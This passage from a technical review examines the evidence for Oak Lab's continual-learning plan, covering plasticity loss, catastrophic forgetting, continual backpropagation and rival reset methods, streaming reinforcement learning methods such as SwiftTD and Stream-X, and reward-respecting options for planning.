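For each weight, IDBD stores the weight itself, a log step size and a trace, while plain SGD stores only the weight. Adam, which developers already commonly use to train networks, also stores two extra numbers per weight. Degris and colleagues note that IDBD and Adam have the same memory and computing requirements, up to constant factors.

The comparison with a released language model is less favorable, because its developers can discard Adam's extra numbers when training ends, while an agent that never stops learning has to keep its own. At four bytes per number, a trillion weights take up 4 terabytes. IDBD raises this to 12 terabytes, and adding FADE, which needs two more numbers per weight, would raise it to 20. The agent also has to spend energy reading and rewriting all these numbers, since they can change at every step.

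The measured overhead depends heavily on the network. One version of MetaOptimize took 44% more time and 33% more memory per update than AdamW on ImageNet, but 13% more time and no extra memory on TinyStories. Both measurements used a single step size shared by the whole network. Using more step sizes would add little overhead, because MetaOptimize already keeps a trace for every weight. For the same reason, using one step size per layer instead of one per weight would remove the step size stored for each weight but not the trace.

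## Experiments on networks that stop learning or forget

Oak Lab's plan for continual deep learning combines learned step sizes with generate and test. The main evidence for generate and test comes from experiments on networks that gradually stop learning. Sutton expects the combination to cure forgetting as well, but forgetting and the loss of learning ability are different failures, and a method can fix one without affecting the other.

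### Two ways for a network to fail

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge when a network trains on new examples. Suppose the cleaning robot estimates values from two features, each with a weight of 1. In corridor A both features are 1, so the estimate is 2, which is correct. In corridor B only the first feature is 1, so the estimate is 1, but the correct value is 0. If the robot spends a month in corridor B, gradient descent lowers the first weight to 0. This corrects the estimate for B but lowers the estimate for A to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would have been right in both corridors, but training in B never changes the second weight because the second feature is always 0 there.

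Loss of plasticity is the decline of a network's ability to learn new things. Each unit in a network's hidden layers computes its output from the weighted sum of its inputs. The most popular kind of unit, called ReLU, outputs 0 whenever that sum is negative. Suppose a unit has one input, which is always between 0 and 1, and a large error pushes its weight to −0.5. The unit's output is then always 0, and a small change to the weight doesn't affect the network's error, so gradient descent doesn't change the weight. Researchers call such a unit dead. A network with many dead units may still do its old task well, but it has fewer units available for learning a new one.

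### ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a walking robot

The best-known demonstration of plasticity loss is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a Nature paper that Sutton co-wrote two years before founding Oak Lab. The researchers paired up the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection to make a long sequence of tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

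The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In a preprint of the same work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

In the second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognize five classes of object from CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting had little effect on the results. Because more classes make the problem harder, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network did better at first but started to fall behind after 40 classes, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. This happened even though it used batch normalization and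 L2 regularization, two standard techniques. Adding continual backpropagation, the paper's own method, removed this loss of accuracy and gave a final accuracy of 76.13%.

The third experiment used a simulated ant-like robot that had to walk forward while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. It had forgotten a good way of walking and could not relearn it. Researchers usually stop such experiments after 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the problem.

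Several popular techniques made plasticity loss worse when Dohare and colleagues tested them on 800 tasks of recognizing handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. With the Adam optimizer, around 60% of the units died. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and normalization, which rescales their outputs, also worsened plasticity loss. L2 regularization, a form of weight decay, reduced it, and Shrink and Perturb, which combines weight decay with random noise, almost eliminated it. Both of these methods worked only in a small range of settings.

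The paper's abstract slightly overstates the need for randomness when it says that only methods that keep adding it preserve plasticity indefinitely. L2 regularization adds no randomness, but the ImageNet network trained with it kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks.

The causes of plasticity loss are only partly clear. Networks that lost plasticity had more dead units, larger weights and more units that duplicated one another. But networks trained with Dropout lost more plasticity than those trained with plain backpropagation, even though the two were about the same on all three measures.

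### How continual backpropagation works

After each ordinary update of the weights, continual backpropagation does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It scores how useful each unit is: usefulness ← 0.99 × usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the absolute outgoing weights).
2. It adds 1 to each unit's age. Only units above a minimum age, the maturity threshold, are eligible for replacement. The threshold was 100 updates for ImageNet, 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for the walking robot.
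3. It multiplies the number of eligible units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. The last layer of the CIFAR-100 network had 512 units and the rate was 0.00001, so the total grew by about 0.005 per update and one unit was due for replacement about every 200 updates.
4. When the total passes 1, it takes the eligible unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, score and age to 0.

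Suppose one unit usually outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2. Its score settles at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Another unit usually outputs 2 and has outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02, so its score settles at 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. The algorithm replaces the second unit, even though it is more active, because its outgoing weights are so small that it has little effect on the next layer.

The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing the network's output. The network loses the old unit's contribution, but a low score means that this was small. The new unit can still learn, because the gradient of an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output and the error. If the output would help to reduce the error, the weight grows. The error can then reach the incoming weights and start to adjust them. The new unit's score starts at the bottom, so the maturity threshold protects it from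 replacement while this happens.

Sutton calls the method generate and test because the random weights generate a candidate and backpropagation tests it. He said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that ordinary backpropagation has random weights only at the start and that learning uses up this variety. The Nature paper traces generate and test to Selfridge's Pandemonium, a 1959 design for recognizing patterns.

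Keeping most of the old network also saves time. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a new network needed about 125 passes to reach a best accuracy that was only slightly higher.

### Tests against rival methods

The most direct recent comparison is less favorable to continual backpropagation. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained the ant-like robot for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. They argue that replacing a whole unit at once can destabilize learning. Their method, CPR, moves a unit's weights only part of the way toward starting values, and moves the weights of less useful units further.

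They counted a collapse whenever the reward per episode fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. CPR had none in 15 runs, while every other method they compared had at least one. Continual backpropagation kept the share of nearly silent units as steady as CPR did but still collapsed at least once, so preventing dead units wasn't enough to keep the robot walking.

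McCutcheon and colleagues also trained agents on a sequence of robot-arm tasks and a sequence of simplified Atari games. The table shows performance at the end of training, and higher scores are better. ReDo and ReGraMa also replace whole units but score them differently.

| Method | Robot-arm tasks | Simplified Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.200 | 52.3 |
| Adam alone | 0.167 | 1.9 |
| ReGraMa | 0.155 | 15.0 |
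| Shrink and Perturb | 0.150 | 3.3 |
| ReDo | 0.137 | 11.5 |
| Continual backpropagation | 0.100 | 5.8 |

Continual backpropagation finished last on the robot-arm tasks, although its average over all of training was well above Adam's. CPR's inventors did these tests themselves, with only five runs per method, and CPR's Atari results varied widely. Still, the tests make it doubtful that the 2024 algorithm is the best form of generate and test.

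Other competing methods act on individual weights instead of replacing units. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) introduced L2 Init, which pulls each weight toward its original random value instead of toward zero. It has one setting to tune and preserved plasticity better than ordinary L2 regularization. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) focuses on single weights close to zero, which usually have little effect on the output.

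*FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes all the weights at once when new data arrive. For each layer, the method looks for the matrix closest to the old weights among those with columns that have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Han and colleagues prove that weights that nearly meet this condition limit how inactive any unit can become. FIRE beat standard reset methods on images, on a language model with about 100 million parameters and in reinforcement learning. But they assume that the network still has access to its old data, and in the image and language tests they also had to know when new data arrived. An agent that learns from a single stream of experience would have neither advantage.

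### Plasticity in language models

Language models lose plasticity too, but slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each at a time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. In the larger models, practice on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Every model eventually got worse at it, and larger models generally held out longer:

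language blocks before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.8269

By this formula, a model twice as large can train on about 77% more tokens before it starts to decline. A model with a billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. The trillion-parameter agent that Oak Lab wants would last for more than 500 trillion, so plasticity loss might hardly matter. But this is a very long extrapolation, since the agent would be over 3,000 times larger than any model in the experiment. These models also updated once per half a million tokens. An agent that updates at every moment would make far more updates from the same amount of data and might decline sooner.

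The three smaller models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages declined as well, so abrupt changes can't be the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not test it, so its value for language models is unknown.

Replacing units may not work well for language models. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that ReDo did little for a small language model. Shrink and Perturb worked, as did spectral regularization, which limits how strongly a layer can stretch its inputs. One explanation they mention is that language models use units smoother than ReLU, and these rarely die completely. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a layer in which more than 95% of the units were nearly silent, so resets may still help.

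Liu and Mou's main finding is that abrupt changes make plasticity loss much worse. One of their networks had to memorize random labels for handwritten digits, with a new set of labels for each task. Its accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks, although every hidden layer used normalization. When Liu and Mou blended each task into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Many of the standard tests may therefore exaggerate the problem for a robot whose battery ages gradually. However, networks in one of the 2024 experiments still lost plasticity when their inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time, though these networks had only five hidden units.

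### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with learned step sizes and generate and test. The two corridors show why he wants both. If the first weight had a tiny step size, a month in corridor B would hardly change it, so the robot would still be right about A but would stay wrong about B, because no other weight affects its estimate there. If generate and test then produces a unit that outputs 1 in B and 0 in A, that unit's outgoing weight can move from 0 to −1, which corrects the estimate for B without changing the estimate for A.

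However, IDBD might not protect the old weight for long enough. In corridor B, the errors keep pushing that weight down, so IDBD would raise the weight's step size. The robot would remember A only if a suitable new unit appeared and removed the error before the step size rose. Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD may behave differently.

Generate and test can also cause forgetting. The usefulness score in continual backpropagation fades by 1% per update, so after a few hundred updates it reflects only recent experience. A unit that recognizes docks on another floor might output 0 for a whole month, and would then be replaced first. The Nature paper says the method "does not tackle the forgetting problem" and suggests a score with a longer memory.

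The closest published experiment to Sutton's recipe uses neither of his two methods exactly. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, introduced UPGD, which changes each weight by this rule:

change in weight = −step size × (gradient + random noise) × (1 − usefulness)

Usefulness here is a number between 0 and 1, based on an estimate of how much the error would rise if the weight were set to 0. Useful weights move less, and the noise keeps useless ones from getting stuck. The protection is mild because, with the scaling that Elsayed and Mahmood chose, the most useful weight still moves about half as fast as one that has no effect on the error. Sutton's tiny step sizes would protect it far more strongly.

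Elsayed and Mahmood tested loss of plasticity and forgetting separately. To test plasticity, they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits every 5,000 images, which makes old features useless. To test forgetting, they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs every 2,500 images. The old features remain useful after each shuffle, so a network that keeps them should do better as the shuffles continue. AdamW peaked at slightly above 40% accuracy, while methods that protect useful weights, including UPGD, kept improving. Two further tests, with 47 kinds of handwritten character and 100 kinds of photograph, combined both problems. UPGD did well in all four tests. Shrink and Perturb kept its plasticity but stayed less accurate on the photographs, and a method that only protected old weights declined in the plasticity test.

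This is good evidence that one update rule can reduce both failures. But the forgetting score measures whether a network builds on its old features. The old label assignments practically never return, so the score doesn't show whether the network could still do an earlier task, as the robot must when it goes back to corridor A.

| Work | Learned step sizes | Generate and test | What the experiments test |
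|---|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | No | Yes | Mainly plasticity |
| Elsayed and Mahmood | No, a usefulness score scales each update | No, noise in the weights | Plasticity and loss of useful features |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Yes, in a single layer | No | Tracking targets that change |
| McCutcheon and colleagues | No | Partial resets | Plasticity and sudden collapse |

None of these experiments combines learned step sizes with generate and test. Ramesh and colleagues paired IDBD with learned rates of forgetting but created no new units. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, a 2026 method by Cho and others is meant to prevent both failures in language models with more than a billion parameters, but its plasticity test covered only eight tasks.

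"Totally curable" is therefore a prediction. Sutton was more careful in his MIT lecture. The Tech reported that he saw solutions taking shape in continual backpropagation and meta-learning, but added, "we don't have it yet". A direct test would train a network on one task, then on others for a long time, and then measure its performance on the first task before any retraining on it.

The learned step sizes are also why Javed thinks such a network needs training from scratch. IDBD would set them from the history of updates, which a finished language model doesn't include. A developer would have to guess the step sizes, and the first new examples could damage old knowledge before the guesses improved. Generate and test doesn't have this problem, because continual backpropagation can start scoring units at any time.

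Some alternatives may take less computation than a full restart. A developer who still has the original training data could replay some of it to learn the step sizes before training the model on new data, though nobody has shown that this would be enough. In their largest image test, Elsayed and Mahmood froze a pretrained network and trained two new layers on top of it. Freezing the network fully protects its old knowledge but also prevents that knowledge from being corrected.

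## Experiments on reinforcement learning without stored data

Most of the tests of forgetting and plasticity used image datasets, which researchers can shuffle and reuse. An agent that learns from its own experience sees each observation only as it happens. Oak Lab wants its agents to learn from each observation when it arrives and then discard it. Researchers call this streaming learning, and until recently it rarely worked with deep networks.

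### Why most agents store their experience

DQN, DeepMind's 2015 program for learning Atari games, stores its last million steps in a replay buffer. It repeatedly draws a random batch of steps from the buffer and learns from the whole batch at once. Most deep reinforcement learning programs since then have stored experience in a similar way.

Random batches help when, for example, the cleaning robot spends an hour in one corridor. Its camera images are all alike, so learning from each in turn would fit the network to that corridor at the expense of the rest of the building. A random batch mixes in other corridors. It also averages out noise, since the mean of 256 independent errors varies only a sixteenth as much as a single error. And because the robot can learn from each moment many times, it can take small, safe steps and still learn a lot from little experience. According to *SwiftTD*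 (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024), the drawbacks are that repeated updates take a lot of computation and that the agent reacts more slowly to what has just happened.

Without a buffer, each update depends on a single noisy sample. Gradients vary greatly between samples, so a step size that barely changes one prediction may push the next far past its target. Temporal-difference learning can then spread the error, because it uses the network's own estimates as targets for other estimates. DeepMind warned in its 2015 paper that DQN without replay "could get stuck in a poor local minimum, or even diverge catastrophically". *Revisiting Adam for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Luțu and Pascanu, 2026) notes that the field spent more than a decade adding buffers and parallel simulations to keep learning stable.

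### Eligibility traces

A plain temporal-difference update corrects only the estimate for the situation the agent has just left. Suppose the robot passes junctions A, B and C on its way to the dock and receives a reward of 10 on arrival. Each junction has its own feature, all estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.2. On the first trip, the only error is 10, when the robot reaches the dock. The estimate for C rises to 2, and the other two stay at 0. The estimate for B first rises on the second trip, by 0.36, and the estimate for A on the third, by about 0.06.

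Eligibility traces speed this up. The agent keeps one extra number for each weight, a trace of how much that weight has influenced recent predictions. At every step it multiplies all the traces by the discount and by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, then adds the present gradient. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the junction where the robot is and 0 for the others. With λ at 0.8, old traces shrink by a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per step. The update is

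change in weight = step size × error × trace

| Junction | Trace when the reward arrives | Estimate after one trip, with traces | Estimate after one trip, without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0 |
| B | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three junctions get some credit on the first trip, and the robot doesn't have to keep any old camera images. The memory required depends on the size of the network, not on how long the robot has been running.

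### SwiftTD

SwiftTD starts from True Online TD(λ), a form of trace learning that stays accurate when step sizes are large. Javed and his co-authors added learned step sizes, a limit on each update, and a way to shrink step sizes that are too large.

The step sizes come from IDBD. In IDBD's original setting, the learner sees the right answer immediately, but SwiftTD's target depends on future rewards. SwiftTD therefore keeps a second trace for each weight, which determines how much an error changes the weight's step size. SwiftTD also divides this change by the current step size. This should help tiny step sizes recover faster than in plain IDBD, but it doesn't remove IDBD's sensitivity to the scale of its targets. Javed and colleagues clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 in their tests.

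The limit applies to the fraction of the error that an update removes:

rate of learning = α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + …

where α is a weight's step size and x is its feature. Suppose 20 features are on (equal to 1), each with a step size of 0.1. The rate is then 2. If the prediction is 0 and the target is 20, the update moves the prediction to 40, which is as wrong as before. With the limit at its default of 0.5, SwiftTD scales the whole update down by a factor of four and the prediction moves to 10.

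Whenever the rate exceeds the limit, SwiftTD also multiplies the step sizes of the active features by 0.9. If the same 20 features kept appearing together and nothing else changed their step sizes, the rate would fall from 2 to below 0.5 after 14 updates.

Javed and colleagues tested SwiftTD on Atari games played by a previously trained program. SwiftTD predicted the discounted sum of future rewards. It received each frame as 112,896 on-or-off features, one for each of 16 shades of gray at each of 84 × 84 pixels, and its prediction was a weighted sum of these features. Each run lasted 216,000 steps, or two hours of play.

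SwiftTD predicted at least as well as True Online TD(λ) in every game, and in some its error was about a tenth as large. In Atlantis and Pooyan, True Online TD(λ) failed at every setting, while SwiftTD learned to anticipate rewards. In Pong, SwiftTD sensibly assigned most of the credit to pixels along the ball's path.

Learned step sizes contributed the most. Removing them made predictions worse in all but one game. Removing the limit made predictions worse in most games, and in Frostbite and Hero, learning diverged at every setting. Shrinking the step sizes often made no difference, probably because they started so small that updates seldom reached the limit.

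This is good evidence that learned step sizes help an agent find a few useful signals among many thousands. However, Javed and colleagues compared SwiftTD with another streaming method, not with replay. They also tuned both methods separately for each game, though they found similar results with shared settings. In a second test, they used SwiftTD only in the last layer of a network and trained the layer of image filters below it with an ordinary method. SwiftTD helped in almost all games.

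### Swift-Sarsa

*Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) extends the method from prediction to choosing actions. The agent learns a separate value function for each action and usually picks an action with a high value.

They tested it on an artificial task modeled on experiments in which animals learn to press a lever for food. The agent receives up to 60,000 on-or-off signals, only two of which matter. Every 50 to 70 steps, one of the two comes on, and the agent must respond with the right one of four actions. The reward arrives four to six steps later. At any moment, about 600 to 6,000 of the other signals are on at random, and their frequency drifts over time.

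The best possible average reward is about 0.014 per step, and random choices would earn about a quarter of that. Over 300,000 steps, Swift-Sarsa came close to the maximum for a wide range of settings, though it did worse with 60,000 signals than with 30,000. Javed and Sutton think such methods could let an agent try out hundreds of millions of features in parallel, because the bad ones would do little harm. OaK needs this ability for its generate and test. But the task is very simple, since a weighted sum of the signals is enough to solve it and a random policy often finds the right action. The paper also doesn't compare Swift-Sarsa with any rival method, and Javed and Sutton say they need to test it on more kinds of problem.

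### Deep networks that learn from a stream

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) studied how to train whole networks without stored data. They first measured how badly existing methods fail at this. They cut the buffers of three standard programs, DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC, a replay method for controlling robots), to a single step. They also tried two older streaming methods with deep networks. Even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each method on each task, most of the five did little better than acting at random. Small and medium-sized buffers also gave poor results, so keeping a short history doesn't solve the problem.

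Their own recipe, Stream-X, combines eligibility traces with these changes:

- It rescales inputs and rewards, using running estimates of their spread.
- It rescales the signals inside each layer and starts with 95% of the weights at zero, so that early updates interfere less with one another.
- It limits how far any weight can move in one update.

The limit works by remembering the largest recent update to each weight:

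largest ← the greater of 0.99995 × largest and |update|

change in weight = step size × update ÷ largest

No weight can move by more than the step size in one update, however extreme the sample, but a weight learns slowly after a shock. If one sample would produce an update a thousand times larger than usual, ordinary updates afterwards shrink by the same factor. That factor takes about 14,000 steps to halve, and full recovery takes around 138,000 steps. This is little more than an hour for an agent that acts 30 times a second, but over two and a half years for a cleaning robot that decides every ten minutes.

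A 2026 revision of the paper introduced this limit. The 2024 version scaled the update for the whole network by the sum of all its traces, so each weight moved less as the network grew. That would have made the method a poor fit for an agent with a trillion parameters.

The revision gives these median scores for two members of the Stream-X family. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means the best result any compared method achieved on that task. Elsayed and colleagues used one setting for each Stream-X method across all its tasks.

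| Tasks | Method | Steps stored | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 Atari games | Stream-SARSA | None | 0.975 |
| | Q-learning | None | 0.148 |
| | DQN, reduced buffer | 1 | Below 0.001 |
| | DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.662 |
| 50 simulated robot tasks | Stream-RAC | None | 0.519 |
| | Actor-critic | None | 0.003 |
| | PPO, reduced buffer | 1 | 0.072 |
| | SAC, reduced buffer | 1 | 0.044 |
| | Better of PPO and SAC on each task | 2,048 or 1,000,000 | 1.0 |

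On Atari, the streaming agent did better than DQN after each had trained for 200 million frames. But DQN is more than a decade old, and there are now much stronger replay methods. On the robot tasks, the streaming agent typically made only about half as much progress as the better of two stored-data methods. A 2024 workshop version of the work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates*, stated that Stream-X matches the sample efficiency of batch methods. That claim looks too strong given the newer robot scores, although the algorithms and training lengths had changed by then.

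Streaming had a clearer advantage when the environment changed. Elsayed and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that switched between rough and slippery every 2 million steps. SAC learned to walk on the first floor, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and stayed poor. Stream-AC, another member of the family, recovered after every switch and did better on its fifth visit to each floor than on its first. Old data in SAC's buffer may explain the initial collapse, but not why SAC was still failing after new data had filled the buffer. Smaller buffers helped only partly. The test also can't show whether Stream-AC remembered how to walk on each floor or quickly relearned it.

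### Choosing the change in the prediction first

*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues including Sutton, describes a method in which the engineer chooses how much of the error an update should remove and the algorithm calculates the step size. Normally, the engineer chooses the step size and accepts whatever change in the prediction results. The paper's idea goes back to a 1967 method for filtering signals.

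For a plain temporal-difference update, the rule is

step size = η ÷ (sum of the squared gradients)

where η (eta) is the fraction of the error to remove. In the cleaning robot's first update, the features were 0.5, 1 and 1, and the error was 1.2. The squares add up to 2.25. If η is 0.5, the step size is 0.22 and the estimate moves by 0.6, from 6 to 6.6. Now suppose the battery sensor reports 50 instead of 0.5, with a correspondingly smaller weight. The squares add up to 2,502 and the step size drops to 0.0002, but the estimate still moves by 0.6. With a fixed step size, the same change of units made the estimate jump by 300.

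With eligibility traces, an update changes many recent predictions at once, so the algorithm limits their combined change instead. For a policy, it controls the change in the probability of the action just taken. The setting in the experiments changed this probability by about 5% per update on average. In a network these calculations are approximate, because they treat a curved function as straight, but in tests without traces, 98% of changes in value were within about 13% of the intended size.

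Sharifnassab and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, with 30 runs per task. After 5 million steps, their agent, Intentional AC, scored 6,227 on a walking humanoid, compared with 4,920 for the 2024 version of Stream-AC. On the four-legged robot it scored 5,513 compared with 4,898, and the gains on two other robots were smaller. Intentional AC also depended less on some of Stream-X's other components. Without reward scaling, Stream-AC's score on the four-legged robot fell to 558, while Intentional AC's was 5,423. Without the rescaling inside each layer, both agents' scores fell by about half.

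The method has a weakness that matters for lifelong learning. When the gradient is very small, the algorithm has to change the weights a lot to get the intended effect, which can disturb predictions about other situations. A safeguard against this didn't improve results in the robot tests, but those tests didn't measure what the agent had forgotten.

Stream-X and Intentional AC both rescale each weight's update by the size of its recent updates or gradients, rather than learning a separate step size for each weight from experience. Degris and colleagues found that this kind of normalization didn't distinguish useful inputs from useless ones. The success of these deep networks is therefore evidence for streaming but not for learned step sizes. Sharifnassab and colleagues suggest adding them next.

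### Physical machines

Streaming learning on real machines predates deep learning. Elsayed and colleagues point out that NASA's X-15 rocket plane used adaptive control, which adjusts a controller after every measurement. But adaptive control only has to estimate a few unknown numbers in known equations, whereas a deep network has to learn almost everything.

*Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (Vasan et al., 2024) gave the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on real robots using only streaming updates. The robots were a robot arm and a mobile robot.

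The 2026 revision of the Stream-X paper adds an experiment in which a four-legged robot, the Open Ant, learned to turn toward a fixed compass direction in a working laboratory while people walked past, other robots moved around, and daylight faded. The robot was still consistently off target after six hours but nearly on target after ten. This shows that a streaming agent can learn over many hours in changing conditions. However, a frozen network that other researchers had already trained on images processed the camera input, so the robot didn't learn to do this itself. The experiment also had no replay agent for comparison.

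Elsayed and colleagues also ran a streaming agent on a microcontroller 4.5 centimeters long, with 512 kilobytes of memory. The agent's network had only 4,539 weights. The chip ran both the learning and the game of Pong, which the agent played against a scripted opponent of medium difficulty. Over 500,000 steps, the agent's win rate rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 steps to about 97% in the last 50,000.

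### Samples, memory and computation

The Pong agent needed about 70 kilobytes for its weights, its traces and its running statistics. A buffer of a million of its small frames would need about a gigabyte. For a cheap device this settles the matter, at least when the agent learns from images. (Other researchers have fitted SAC onto a microcontroller for a simulated pendulum, which needs only a few numbers per step.)

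The memory advantage becomes negligible in very large networks. At a trillion parameters, Stream-X would need 12 terabytes for its weights, traces and running maximums. Storing a million Atari frames would add about 7 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that. So Oak Lab's long-term agent would save almost no memory by giving up a buffer of this size.

The strongest case for streaming is that it saves computation. Sharifnassab and colleagues estimate that one Intentional AC update takes 46 arithmetic operations for every weight in one of its networks, while one SAC update takes 6,433, about 140 times as many. Nearly all of the difference arises because each SAC update processes a batch of 256 old steps, whereas Intentional AC learns from each step once. For each step it processes, SAC needs only about 25 operations per weight, fewer than Intentional AC.

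They then compared the two methods with the same total computation. Intentional AC had its full 5 million steps, and SAC had about 36,000.

| Simulated robot | Intentional AC | SAC with equal computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 144 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 1,383 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 302 |
| Humanoid | 6,227 | 402 |
| HumanoidStandup | 189,000 | 89,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,515 | 257 |

The gaps are huge, but SAC had less than 1% as much experience. An engineer with so little computing power would probably use smaller batches or update less often, and the comparison doesn't include SAC with those settings. For a physical robot, experience can be scarcer than computation. At 20 decisions a second, 5 million steps take almost three days. Replay may then be worth the extra computation, since the stored-data methods usually performed better on the robot tasks with the same amount of experience.

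Only the comparison of computation per step supports Oak Lab's claim that its agents could need far less computing power. It supports the claim when its agents are compared with agents that replay their experience, but much less when they are compared with language models. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so there is little repetition to remove.

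OaK would also use some of the computation it saved for planning. Replay improves an agent's estimates between real steps using stored experience, and planning does so using a learned model. If a planning update took as much computation as an Intentional AC update, an agent that made about 140 planning updates per step would use as much computation as SAC. The amount of computation OaK saves therefore depends on how much each planning update improves the agent's estimates.

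## Experiments on subtasks, options and planning

One planning update can replace many if it uses the model of a good option. Researchers have shown this in small grids, usually after choosing the options or subgoals themselves. There is much less evidence that an agent can find good options on its own, learn models of them and plan with those models, as the second half of OaK requires.

### What ready-made options are worth

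The standard test is the four-room grid from 1999, where Sutton and colleagues planned in far fewer sweeps with ready-made hallway options than with ordinary actions.

Each sweep with options also took less computation. An action moved the agent in the intended direction two times out of three and in one of the other three directions otherwise. With actions alone, the planner considered four actions with four outcomes each, or 16 combinations per cell. Only two hallway options applied in a typical cell, and each could end in two places, which makes 4 combinations. This advantage disappeared when the goal was in the middle of a room, because the planner then needed the actions as well as the options.

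In a second test, agents learned by trial and error instead of planning. Those with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even on their first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only hallway options did worse than the others in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

Both tests measure the value of good options and leave open how an agent would find them.

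### A subtask that keeps the original reward

In their 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, Sutton and colleagues gave a rule for turning a feature into a subtask. The agent tries to find a policy and a stopping rule that maximize the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹ × z(s)

The R's are the ordinary rewards, K is the number of steps before the option stops, and s is the situation where it stops. The last term contains the stopping value z, which for feature i is

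z(s) = V(s) + (bᵢ − wᵢ) × xᵢ(s)

V(s) is the agent's ordinary value estimate, xᵢ(s) is the feature, and wᵢ is its current weight. The bonus weight bᵢ is one of the highest values wᵢ takes over time.

Suppose the cleaning robot has weights of 8 for battery charge and 2 for having the dock in view, and the dock's weight has sometimes been as high as 6. If the robot stops with a charge of 0.25 and the dock in view, its ordinary value is 4, the bonus is (6 − 2) × 1 = 4, and the stopping value is 8. If it stops with the same charge but no dock in view, the stopping value is 2. Without discounting, the robot would therefore give up to 6 points of reward to end in view of the dock. The option stops when the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

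Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and solving it would teach the agent nothing new. The bonus prepares the agent for times when the feature is worth more than it is now, so Sutton and his co-authors recommend subtasks only for features whose weights vary. If a weight never changes, the agent can learn its effect once and doesn't need to plan for it again.

### Why options that ignore reward plan badly

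Many earlier methods had the agent reach a subgoal by the shortest route, regardless of reward. Sutton and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A gray area lies between the start and the hallway, and each step into it gives a reward of −1. The best route goes around the gray area and takes 18 steps. With a discount of 0.99, it is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

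The researchers chose the hallway as the subgoal. The reward-respecting option went around the gray area to reach it, while the shortest-path option went straight through. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with actions alone, but slower with the shortest-path option.

The difference arises because the planning update uses an option only where it is better than every alternative. Any route that crosses a gray cell has a negative total, because the agent receives the penalty before it collects the reward of 1. The shortest-path option is therefore never the best choice from the start. The planner must still evaluate it at every update, making five predictions instead of four.

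The size of the bonus also matters. With a bonus weight of 100, the agent ignored the penalties and took the shortest path. With a weight of 10, its route was a compromise, but planning was still fast. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later. The method tolerates some error in the bonus weight, but a very large weight removes its advantage.

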